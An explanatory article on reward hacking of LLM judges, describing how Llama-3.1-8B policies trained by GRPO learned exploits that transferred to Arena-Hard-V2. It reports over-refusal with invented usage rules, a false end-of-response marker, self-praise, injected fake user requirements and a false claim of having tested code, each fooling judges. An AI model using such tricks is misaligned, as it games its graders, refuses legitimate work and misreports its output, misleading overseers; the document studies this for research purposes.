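# Reward hacking of LLM judges that transfers to other benchmarks

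## Language models as graders in training and in benchmarks

Reward hacking of an LLM judge occurs when a language model in training learns to get high scores from the language model that grades it, without giving better answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 and other leading models of 2025 on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, even though it refused to write what the prompts asked for. The benchmark's grader was a language model that had not been used to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

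Developers improve a language model after its initial training largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, something scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a maths problem with a known result, or a program with tests, the score can come from a ground-truth check, which compares the answer with the known one or runs the code. Essays and advice have no such check. People can rate them, but human rating is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs many ratings. Liu and colleagues used about 117,000 training prompts and sampled eight answers each time a prompt came up, so a single pass through the prompts requires more than 900,000 grades. Developers therefore usually use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers.

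The policy is the model being trained, and the training judge is the judge whose scores serve as its reward. Benchmarks for open-ended answers also lack an answer key, so they use LLM judges too. Here, a benchmark judge is one that grades the finished policy and is not used to train it.

A pointwise judge scores each answer by itself, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the pointwise scale ran from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gave 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4. For pairwise judging, they compared each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt and used the share of comparisons it won as the reward. Pairwise judging takes more compute, because eight answers need eight pointwise gradings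 but form 28 pairs.

Language models used as judges make mistakes, both in training and in benchmarks, and training can unintentionally reward a policy for exploiting them. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. An exploit is a kind of answer that a judge rates far above its quality. An exploit transfers if a policy learned it against its training judge and it also works on a judge that wasn't used in training.

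### How training reinforces an answer that fools the judge

Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each answer. The algorithm computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the policy to make every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. Larger advantages, whether positive or negative, produce stronger updates.

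Suppose the judge gives seven answers a 4 and one answer an 8. The mean is 4.5, so seven answers lie 0.5 below it and one lies 3.5 above it. The variance is (7 × 0.25 + 12.25) / 8 = 1.75, and the standard deviation is about 1.32. The best answer therefore gets an advantage of 3.5 / 1.32, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.5 / 1.32, or about −0.38. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the group size and on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance would lower the best answer's advantage to about +2.47.

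This arithmetic is the same whatever the judge's reason for giving the 8. If the eighth answer was a better essay, the policy learns to write better essays, but if it was a mediocre essay that got the 8 because its closing line praised it, the policy learns self-praise just as fast. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces the self-praise along with the rest of the essay.

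When the other answers in a group all score the same, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the judge's error. If the odd answer had scored 5 instead of 8, its advantage would still be +2.65. A judge that overrates a phrase by one point therefore produces as strong a training signal as one that overrates it by four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later proposal to drop the division, partly because it gives too much weight to prompts whose scores vary little. Liu and colleagues kept the division. Without it, the advantage would be +3.5 for a score of 8 and about +0.88 for a score of 5.

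As the exploit spreads through a group, training shifts from mainly rewarding answers that contain it to mainly penalizing answers that don't. The figures below use the same formula and assume a judge that gives an 8 to any answer with the exploit and a 4 to any answer without it.

| Answers with the exploit, out of 8 | Advantage of an answer with it | Advantage of an answer without it |
|---|---|---|
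| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

At first the update mostly raises the probability of the rare answer that fools the judge, and near the end it mostly lowers the probability of the rare answer that still does the task. Once all eight answers to a prompt use the exploit, their scores are equal and every advantage is zero. The prompt then gives no training signal, so the policy keeps using the exploit.

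A single training step does not make a rare exploit common, because GRPO limits how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. With Liu and colleagues' settings, the policy gains nothing further once a token is 1.3 times as likely as before. But these increases compound. Ten rounds at the limit would make a rare token almost 14 times as likely, and these training runs lasted up to 1,200 steps. For training to amplify an exploit, it only has to turn up by chance often enough for the judge to reward it.

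### How Arena-Hard-V2 turns verdicts into a score

The benchmark on which the refusing policy did so well is Arena-Hard-V2. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, which was built from questions people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models answered better. The current version has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) counts 253 of the hard prompts as coding and 247 as mathematics. The judge always compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, which is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

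On the hard prompts, the judge must first write its own answer, then compare both candidates with it, correct their mistakes and weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It then gives one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. Because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, it judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The hard prompts therefore yield 1,000 verdicts per model. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. Arena, the organisation behind the benchmark, chose graded verdicts so that a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one.

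A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, then assigns each model a strength. The larger the difference between two models' strengths, the more likely the stronger one is to win. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1.1 means the stronger model should win about 75% of the time. The published score is a model's estimated chance of beating the baseline, as a percentage, so the baselines themselves score exactly 50.0. Strong preferences count three times, so a score of 90 is a weighted win rate, not the share of prompts the model won.

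The choice of judge is not settled. Yorke notes that the benchmark's code uses GPT-4.1 by default, while its documentation names Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, used Gemini on the grounds that GPT-4.1 rates OpenAI's models too highly, since the top seven models in its ranking all came from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1 because its versions are clearly labelled and its results are easier to reproduce.

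Style control adjusts for judges' known tendency to reward long and heavily formatted answers. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the densities of headers, bold type and lists. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates how much each feature sways the judge and removes that effect from the models' strengths, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

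Style control works against padding. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to explain everything in as much detail as possible, and its score on the original benchmark rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control on, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. They concluded that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or formatting. That is a fair reading of their experiment, but the correction covers only four features. A false statement about the user's request, or a paragraph declaring the answer excellent, affects the correction only through its length and markup.

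Style control can also change scores by a large amount. In the creative writing results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, it raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 22.8 to 47.2 and lowers OpenThinker2-32B, a smaller open model, from 35.3 to 4.2. A score is hard to interpret unless the report states whether style control was on. *RLBFF* left it off, on the grounds that its calculation method makes scores impossible to reproduce.

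Chance affects the overall score much less. Yorke ran the default GPT-4.1 judge repeatedly on the same answers to the hard prompts. The result changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts, but most of those changes cancelled out, and the score moved by about one point. Differences of a point or two can still reorder neighbouring models. The same model came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in three identical runs. But noise that small cannot place a model that refuses its tasks among the top models.

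Researchers also had good reason to trust this kind of benchmark. Li and colleagues tested the original Arena-Hard, which used different prompts, an older baseline model and GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. With style control applied to both rankings, its ranking of twenty well-known models agreed 98.6% with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, by a measure that gives credit only where both rankings separate two models with confidence. But those were released chat models giving mostly ordinary answers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the benchmark can fairly score a policy that a thousand training steps have pushed toward text that a judge overrates.

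### Proxy reward and gold reward

Researchers knew well before 2026 that a policy can overfit its grader, but the standard experiment on this made the problem look easy to detect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimize a policy against an imperfect reward before real quality suffers. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model (a language model adapted to output a single number for an answer) in place of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy only, while the gold model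 scored the same answers for measurement.

The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with the formula R = d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants for a given proxy and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The formula fits the curves well except very close to the start. It puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like early stopping, in that it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

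If the proxy were true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for luck, so quality would rise more slowly than the proxy. With equal variance in the noise and the quality, for example, a gain of 2 on the proxy would bring a gain of 1 in quality. The gold score instead falls, and the natural explanation is that the policy had moved into answers where the proxy is badly wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimization" for this stage, in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, and notes that the same rise and fall has since appeared in training methods that use no separate reward model.

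If a policy exploits the errors of one particular grader, a grader with different errors should give its answers lower scores. Anyone worried about reward hacking can therefore keep a second judge out of training and watch for the two judges' scores to diverge. Different judges do seem to have different errors. Yorke measured agreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same pairs of answers at 0.44, compared with 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By this reasoning, a policy that scores higher with both its training judge and an unfamiliar benchmark judge has probably improved.

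The rule claims more than the 2022 experiment can support. Gao and colleagues defined quality as the gold model's score, so their design could not account for a policy that fooled the gold model as well. Liu and colleagues used the same design, but their gold model was an LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. This gold-standard judge is stronger than the judges used in training, and the experiment uses its scores to measure quality, but it is still a language model reading text from a policy trained to get high scores.

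## A pointwise training judge and a high score on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues tested whether a reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, makes a better training judge than one that gives the score directly. Reasoning judges had done better on fixed tests of judging, but those tests only measure how well a judge rates existing answers, not what a policy would learn from it. Policies trained against reasoning judges got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, while those trained against non-reasoning judges got poor ones. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the policies had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well.

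### A small judge that imitates a large one

In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b first scored a large set of answers. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned to imitate that scoring and became the training judge. The policy, Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then learned to get high scores from Qwen3-4B.

Liu and colleagues picked gpt-oss-120b partly because its weights are public, which let them record its reasoning along with its scores. They did not use a Qwen3 model for this role because the training judges were Qwen3 models, and the shared family might have biased the results.

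The answers came from the Tulu 3 preference mixture, an open collection of prompts with two answers each. The researchers took 100,000 entries with answers from a pool of different language models, and filtering left about 164,000 examples. gpt-oss-120b scored each example with a whole number from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to consider first how precisely an answer carries out the request, and only then qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. An answer was supposed to contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. Under these rules, a refusal to write a harmless essay should score close to 0.

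Qwen3-4B was trained as a judge in two stages. The first was distillation, which trained it to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and the score that followed. The second used GRPO with a reward of 1 − d²/81, where d is the difference between its score and gpt-oss-120b's. A one-point difference reduced the reward by about 0.01, a three-point difference by 0.11, and a nine-point difference to zero. An output without a valid score received −1. The second stage mostly fixed formatting. It reduced the share of a judge's outputs that were malformed, for example because the text never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

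The finished judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 on 738 test examples (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the test examples were ordinary answers from the same collection as the training examples, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the judge would score text optimized for high scores from it. A non-reasoning judge built on Qwen3-14B agreed slightly more closely, at 0.88, but the policies trained against it still ended with low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

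### Twelve hundred steps against the judge

Llama-3.1-8B trained on prompts that the judge, Qwen3-4B, had not trained on. The judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring each answer. The reward was the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge puts 60% on a 9, 30% on an 8 and 10% on a 2, the reward is 8.0.

Liu and colleagues used the expected score because it separates answers more finely than a whole number does. In this example, a score based only on the most likely verdict, a 9, would ignore the 10% chance of a 2. If the policy changes the answer so that this 10% moves to the 9, the reward rises from 8.0 to 8.7, even though the most likely verdict hasn't changed. The policy can therefore keep raising its reward by increasing the probability of a verdict that is already the most likely.

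The run lasted up to 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours on 64 Nvidia A100 processors, half for the policy and half for the judge. The researchers did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, because they had not found that doing so improved the results.

They scored saved versions of the policy on 1,000 held-out prompts, once with the training judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. Both scores rose fairly slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. By the end, the training judge was giving nearly the maximum reward, and gpt-oss-120b's scores were also very high. The gold score did not turn downward as it had in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, so anyone watching for the two judges to diverge would have concluded that the policy was getting better.

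Liu and colleagues take the late acceleration as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration. The arithmetic of GRPO is consistent with this. If one answer in 10,000 contains the exploit, less than 0.1% of groups of eight answers include it, so almost every group trains the policy on something else. At one answer in 100, about 8% of groups include the exploit, and at one in ten, 57% do. Each increase gives the judge more chances to reward the exploit, so slow growth can turn into a sudden rise. A team that stopped at step 600 would probably have seen modest gains and never seen the exploit become common.

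It is less clear how the exploit developed during training. The researchers print only one answer from this policy, from step 1,100, when the strategy was complete. The strategy's several parts may have appeared together or one after another.

### What the policy wrote

In the printed example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The answer opens with a short refusal that cites platform rules against this kind of writing and offers help with other things, such as study tips. A line then marks the end of the response, but the output continues for much longer. After this false ending, there is a comment that the response refused correctly, gave a clear reason and offered alternatives.

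The next part looks like background information. It restates the user's request and sets out a made-up usage policy that bans essays, texts of a given length and questions about habits. The rest of the output repeats many times that the request breaks these rules and that the refusal was right.

The model invented rules to fit the request, since an ordinary ban on harmful content would not cover an essay about self-improvement. A different prompt needs different rules, so the model had learned a method it could adapt to each request. This makes the exploit harder to catch than a fixed phrase, which a simple text filter could remove.

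Liu and colleagues describe the strategy as a combination of over-refusal, prompt injection and inflated self-assessment. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Prompt injection means adding text to what a model reads so that the model mistakes it for instructions or trustworthy context. Here, the injected text is the false ending and the invented rules. Inflated self-assessment is praise of the answer within the answer.

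Other research groups have seen the self-praise on its own. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model was trained against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for, and the judge could give such answers high scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders. These models were trained in different set-ups from Llama-3.1-8B, so training against an LLM judge seems to readily produce self-praise.

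The researchers concluded that the refusing policy relied on its exploit throughout after reading about 100 outputs and finding the strategy consistently. If they picked those outputs at random and all of them followed the pattern, one can be 95% confident that at least 97% of the policy's answers do. They did not ask people to rate the answers, but that hardly matters here, since someone who asked for an essay and got a refusal on invented grounds clearly hasn't received one. Human ratings would be more useful for answers that attempt the task and do it badly, where it is harder to tell how far the judge's score exceeds the quality.

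### Why the gold-standard judge gave the refusal a 9

The researchers also print gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about the 350-word request. Near the start, the judge writes that the policy disallows such an essay, as though the invented rules were real and applied to the conversation. It then quotes the answer it is grading, but only to the end of the refusal. The judge treated everything after the false ending as background, although its instructions defined all the text between two real markers as part of the answer.

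The judge approved of the refusal on the grounds that it was correct, gave a clear reason and offered alternatives. The answer's self-assessment gives the same grounds in nearly the same words. The judge's reasoning also cited the rule that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. Under that rule, a refusal should have earned a low score, but the judge reasoned that the user had asked for something disallowed, so refusing was correct. It noted that there was no adversarial content and gave the answer a 9, the top score.

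On this reading, the false ending makes the invented rules look as if they came from somewhere else, the rules make a failure count as the right answer, and the self-assessment gives the judge a verdict to adopt. But this reading rests on one judgment, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its verdict. Removing the parts of the exploit one at a time and rescoring the answers would show which parts matter. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

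Another weakness was that the judge's prompt included the user's request and the answer, but no information about where the chatbot was running or what its operator allowed. Real chatbots work under rules that users never see, so a mention of platform rules is not absurd in itself. But a careful human grader with the same two texts would probably have wondered why the rules appeared inside the answer, after a line saying that the answer was over.

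The prompt had warned the judge about this kind of exploit. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had noticed that policies tended to write text designed to win high scores, so they put markers around the answer and added a rule telling the judge to check for such text and treat any answer containing it as very poor. The training judge's prompt had the same rule. Training could therefore only reinforce an exploit that worked despite the rule, because one that the judge recognised would have earned a low reward.

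Later changes to the prompt did not get gpt-oss-120b to detect the exploit either. Over several attempts, the researchers varied the prompt's format, content and structure, aimed it at the pattern they had found, and added rules to the system prompt, the part of the input that a model should give the most weight. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind, including teaching it which sources of instructions take priority. The policy had never trained against the altered prompts, so its success did not depend on the exact wording of the original. The researchers give no scores for the altered prompts, so some of them may have helped a little.

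### The scores on Arena-Hard-V2

High scores from gpt-oss-120b are only weak evidence that an exploit transfers. That judge never rewarded the policy directly, but the training judge had learned from its reasoning and scores, so an answer that fooled the training judge had a good chance of fooling gpt-oss-120b too. Policies trained with a Qwen3-4B judge that had not been taught to imitate gpt-oss-120b improved little in gpt-oss-120b's scoring.

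Arena-Hard-V2 is a better test, because its judge, GPT-4.1, was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 also compares two answers instead of scoring one, so it sees the refusal next to another model's answer to the same prompt, which might make the refusal easier to spot. The benchmark's prompts also come from a different source than the training prompts. But the benchmark was easier to exploit in one respect, because its instructions to GPT-4.1, unlike the training judge's, contain no warning about answers written to win a high score.

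The table gives the policy's scores alongside those of selected models.

| Model | Creative writing, with style control | Creative writing, without | Hard prompts, with style control | Hard prompts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 48.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
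| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 22.8 | 27.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.6 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 14.8 |

On creative writing with style control, only o3 scored higher than the policy among the 28 models Liu and colleagues used for comparison. The policy's confidence interval runs from 87.2 to 91.3 and DeepSeek-R1's from 87.8 to 90.4, so the two can't be reliably ranked. A score of 89.6 corresponds to odds of almost nine to one of beating the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

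The researchers do not report a score for the original Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact gain is unknown, but it must be large. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a tuned version of a much bigger model from the same series, scores only 36.4 on creative writing. Qwen3-4B, the model from which the researchers built the training judge, scores 18.6. It would be very surprising if a judge built on such a weak writer had taught an 8-billion-parameter model to write nearly as well as o3, and the outputs show that it did not.

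Style control doesn't protect against this exploit. It raises the policy's score from 85.6 to 89.6 on creative writing and from 34.4 to 39.1 on hard prompts. If length and heavy formatting had produced the high scores, style control would have lowered them, so the exploit works through the claims in the text.

The exploit probably worked on the hard prompts too, only less often. The score of 39.1 on these prompts was lower than the scores of 15 of the 28 models, but it is far above what one would expect from Llama-3.1-8B. Nemotron-70B scored 8.2 on the same prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.4.

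Several differences between the two parts of the benchmark could explain why. GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before judging answers to the hard prompts, but not before judging creative writing. A judge that has just solved a coding problem may be less likely to accept that the request was forbidden. Programming and maths answers also depend less on taste, and the baseline for the hard prompts, o3-mini, is a reasoning model. The experiment does not separate these explanations. None of the differences is a reliable defence, because a policy trained with a pairwise judge later scored 86.2 on the same hard prompts.

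Why the exploit worked on GPT-4.1 is partly guesswork, because the paper includes neither an Arena-Hard answer from this policy nor GPT-4.1's reasoning about one. If GPT-4.1 treats the invented rules as forbidding the request, then in a comparison it could judge the refusal correct and the other model's story a violation. That would explain how a refusal can beat a real attempt at the task, but it is an inference from the gpt-oss-120b judgment and how the format works.

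### Other policies and other judges

The result comes from one Llama policy. Liu and colleagues trained two others in the same way, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Both got increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but neither reached the same level on Arena-Hard-V2. The researchers suggest that the starting models explain the difference, but they give no scores. So an exploit can get high scores from a gold-standard judge without transferring well to a benchmark. They also don't report a second run of the Llama policy with a different random seed. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it by chance, so another run might have found a weaker exploit, or found this one later.

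The two judges that the policy fooled outside training, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, also both come from OpenAI, and they may share training data or methods that leave them with similar weaknesses. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other judge, would have tested the exploit on another developer's model, but the researchers report no result with it.

Later experiments are relevant to parts of the finding but do not repeat it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on school maths problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used to check their verdicts. Over 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations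 where Wang recorded it. In one of them, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% as accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

In a control where Wang based the reward on the known answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its accuracy had stayed flat under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even in the control, which makes its flat accuracy harder to interpret. Both results concern the first part of what happened to Llama-3.1-8B, where the training judge's score rose but the answers didn't improve. The exploits look quite different, since Wang's policies produced fluent solutions with wrong results instead of refusals.

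In the same experiments, judges of about the same size differed widely. Each judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that had trained against it, and the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 28% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 27% to 89% for OLMo-2-7B. These figures measure how easily training can exploit a judge, not transfer. Still, the differences suggest that GPT-4.1's response to the refusals is a poor guide to how another developer's model would respond.

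Two other papers give conflicting evidence about what the missing Gemini result would have been. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy from Google's Gemma family learned to pass its own grading with wrong maths answers, and in most of the runs checked, a Qwen judge also became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Exploits can therefore transfer from one developer's models to another's. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a judge from the same family as the training reward understated the damage that training had done to a model's medical advice. If GPT-4.1 is similarly lenient towards the refusals because it is related to the model that the training judge imitated, Gemini 2.5 would have scored the policy below 89.6. One more run of the benchmark, with Gemini judging the same answers, could show how far below.

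## The same experiment with a pairwise training judge

The judge used to train the refusing policy scored answers one at a time, while GPT-4.1 compares them in pairs on Arena-Hard-V2. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B against a pairwise judge. This policy learned a different exploit, which changes what the judge treats as the user's request, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

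The researchers built the judge much as before. gpt-oss-120b compared pairs of answers and picked the better one in each. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size of the pointwise judge, to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and choices. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when its choice matched gpt-oss-120b's, 0 when it didn't, and −1 when its output was invalid. The trained judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of test pairs, compared with 85.0% for the original Qwen3-8B. Its prompt again included the warning about answers written to win a high score. It also ruled out ties, so the judge had to pick a winner even when two answers were nearly identical.

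### A reward that always averages one half

An answer's reward is its win rate against the other answers in its group. In a group of eight, an answer that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight answers to 120 for sixteen. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did not run larger pairwise experiments.

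Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the eight answers share 28 wins. On average, each answer wins 3.5 of its 7 comparisons, a win rate of one half, whether all eight are excellent essays or all eight are refusals. The average reward is "constantly zero", as the paper describes it, only after GRPO has subtracted the group's mean.

Because a constant average cannot show whether the policy is improving, the researchers had the judges compare its answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. The policy became strong, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. A policy trained against a non-reasoning pairwise judge showed severe reward hacking in the same test, as in the pointwise experiments.

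Win rates also change how strongly training reinforces an exploit. If the judge ranks the eight answers consistently, their win rates are 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The best answer then gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the answers differ greatly or hardly at all. In the earlier pointwise example, a single answer with the exploit got +2.65, but the training signal disappeared once all eight answers used it. Here the single answer gets only +1.53, but the signal remains when all eight use the exploit. Each answer takes part in seven comparisons, so without ties it cannot win exactly half of them, and some answers must finish above average and others below. Training then favours the version of the exploit that works best on the judge. This may be partly why this policy's exploit became so effective, although the experiment does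 not test it.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) deliberately uses the same property. It trains an 8-billion-parameter policy mainly on ground-truth checks. When these give every answer in a group the same reward, an LLM judge compares the answers' reasoning in a round-robin tournament, and the win rates become the reward. The best version of the method beat training on ground-truth checks alone by 7.6% on average across maths, science and coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks are scored against known answers or by running the code, so a fooled judge cannot explain the gain. Ranking answers that would otherwise tie can help when the judge prefers better answers, but it trains the policy to refine an exploit when the judge prefers answers that use one.

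### Scores with and without style control

The table compares the pairwise policy with the pointwise policy, o3 and GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge.

| Model | Creative writing, with style control | Creative writing, without | Hard prompts, with style control | Hard prompts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
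| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |

Without style control, the pairwise policy scores highest on both parts, well ahead of o3. With style control, it comes second to o3 on both, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the hard prompts, the interval is 84.9 to 87.9 for the policy and 85.9 to 88.1 for o3. GPT-4.1 also rated the policy's answers to these coding and maths prompts far above its own answers.

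Li and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.3 on the original Arena-Hard, where its opponent was an early version of GPT-4, a much weaker model than o3-mini. A model that usually lost to early GPT-4 is very unlikely to have become nearly as good as o3.

Style control lowered the policy's score by 8.4 points on creative writing and 11 points on the hard prompts. Point differences understate changes near the top of the scale. On creative writing, the score fell from 99.2 to 90.8, which means the odds of beating the baseline fell from 124:1 to about 10:1. On the hard prompts, the odds fell from about 35:1 to about 6:1. Style control removed much of the policy's apparent advantage but still left it level with o3.

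The pointwise policy's scores instead rose by four to five points under style control. Style control can therefore affect two exploits learned by the same starting model quite differently. A large drop under style control is also not a dependable sign of reward hacking, since OpenThinker2-32B, an ordinary model, dropped much further on creative writing.

It is hard to say how much of the pairwise policy's success came from length and formatting. Much of the extra length in its answers consists of false statements about the request, and the correction cannot separate the effect of length from that of the statements. The length penalty also levels off. An answer five times as long as its opponent gets a length difference of 0.67, one ten times as long gets 0.82, and the difference cannot exceed 1.

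### Requirements the user never set

The researchers print one example, in which a user asks for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy writes a short script and states that it has been tested on a Mac, though the policy had no way to test it. It then restates the user's request with added requirements that the answer have exactly two headings with particular names, end with the word "done", and contain exactly the script that the policy has just written.

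The policy then gives an answer in that format and declares that the answer meets every requirement. It follows this with dozens of lines announcing the end of the output, the file or the conversation. Between these lines, it repeats the altered request several times, formatted as though it came from the user.

Unlike the refusing policy, which invented rules that made doing nothing correct, this policy attempts the task and invents rules that make the other answer wrong. The other model wrote its answer without seeing the added requirements, so it could meet them only by luck. Because the policy demands its own script, even a perfect script from another model would fail. This would explain how the win rate got so close to 100%.

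In its recorded verdict, GPT-4.1 followed the altered request throughout. For hard prompts, the benchmark instructs the judge to write its own answer first, which should give it an independent standard. But the judge has already received both candidates' answers by then, and GPT-4.1's own answer copied the policy's script and the invented format. It then listed the invented rules as the user's requirements. It faulted o3-mini's answer, a more detailed script with instructions for use, for having the wrong headings, libraries and ending. It praised the policy's answer as concise, although the full text runs for pages, and called it significantly better.

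The winning script would stop with an error before saving any images, because it calls a `screenshot` function that does not exist in MoviePy, the video library it uses. GPT-4.1 reproduced the call in its own answer. Running the code would have exposed the error, but the benchmark relies only on the judge's reading of the code.

Swapping the order of the answers did not stop the exploit either. In the recorded verdict, the policy's answer came second, so the altered request was the last thing the judge read. If the exploit worked only in that position, the policy would lose most comparisons in which its answer came first and would score nearer 50. It scored 97.2, so it won in both positions on nearly all prompts.

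During training, each answer was compared with other answers from the same policy. An answer that added a requirement to the request and met it would tend to beat answers that ignored the requirement. Once most answers did this, each comparison would involve two different versions of the request, and the one stated more insistently might win. That would explain the repetition and the endless closing lines, but the paper includes no answers from earlier in training that could confirm it.

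### Pairwise judging as a safeguard

There are good reasons to expect comparisons to resist reward hacking. People often find it easier to say which of two similar answers is better than to score each one consistently. A benchmark's fixed opponent also gives the judge an example of an honest attempt. Researchers now use win rates as rewards in several areas, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses the same all-pairs design as one of its baselines for training models to write long answers.

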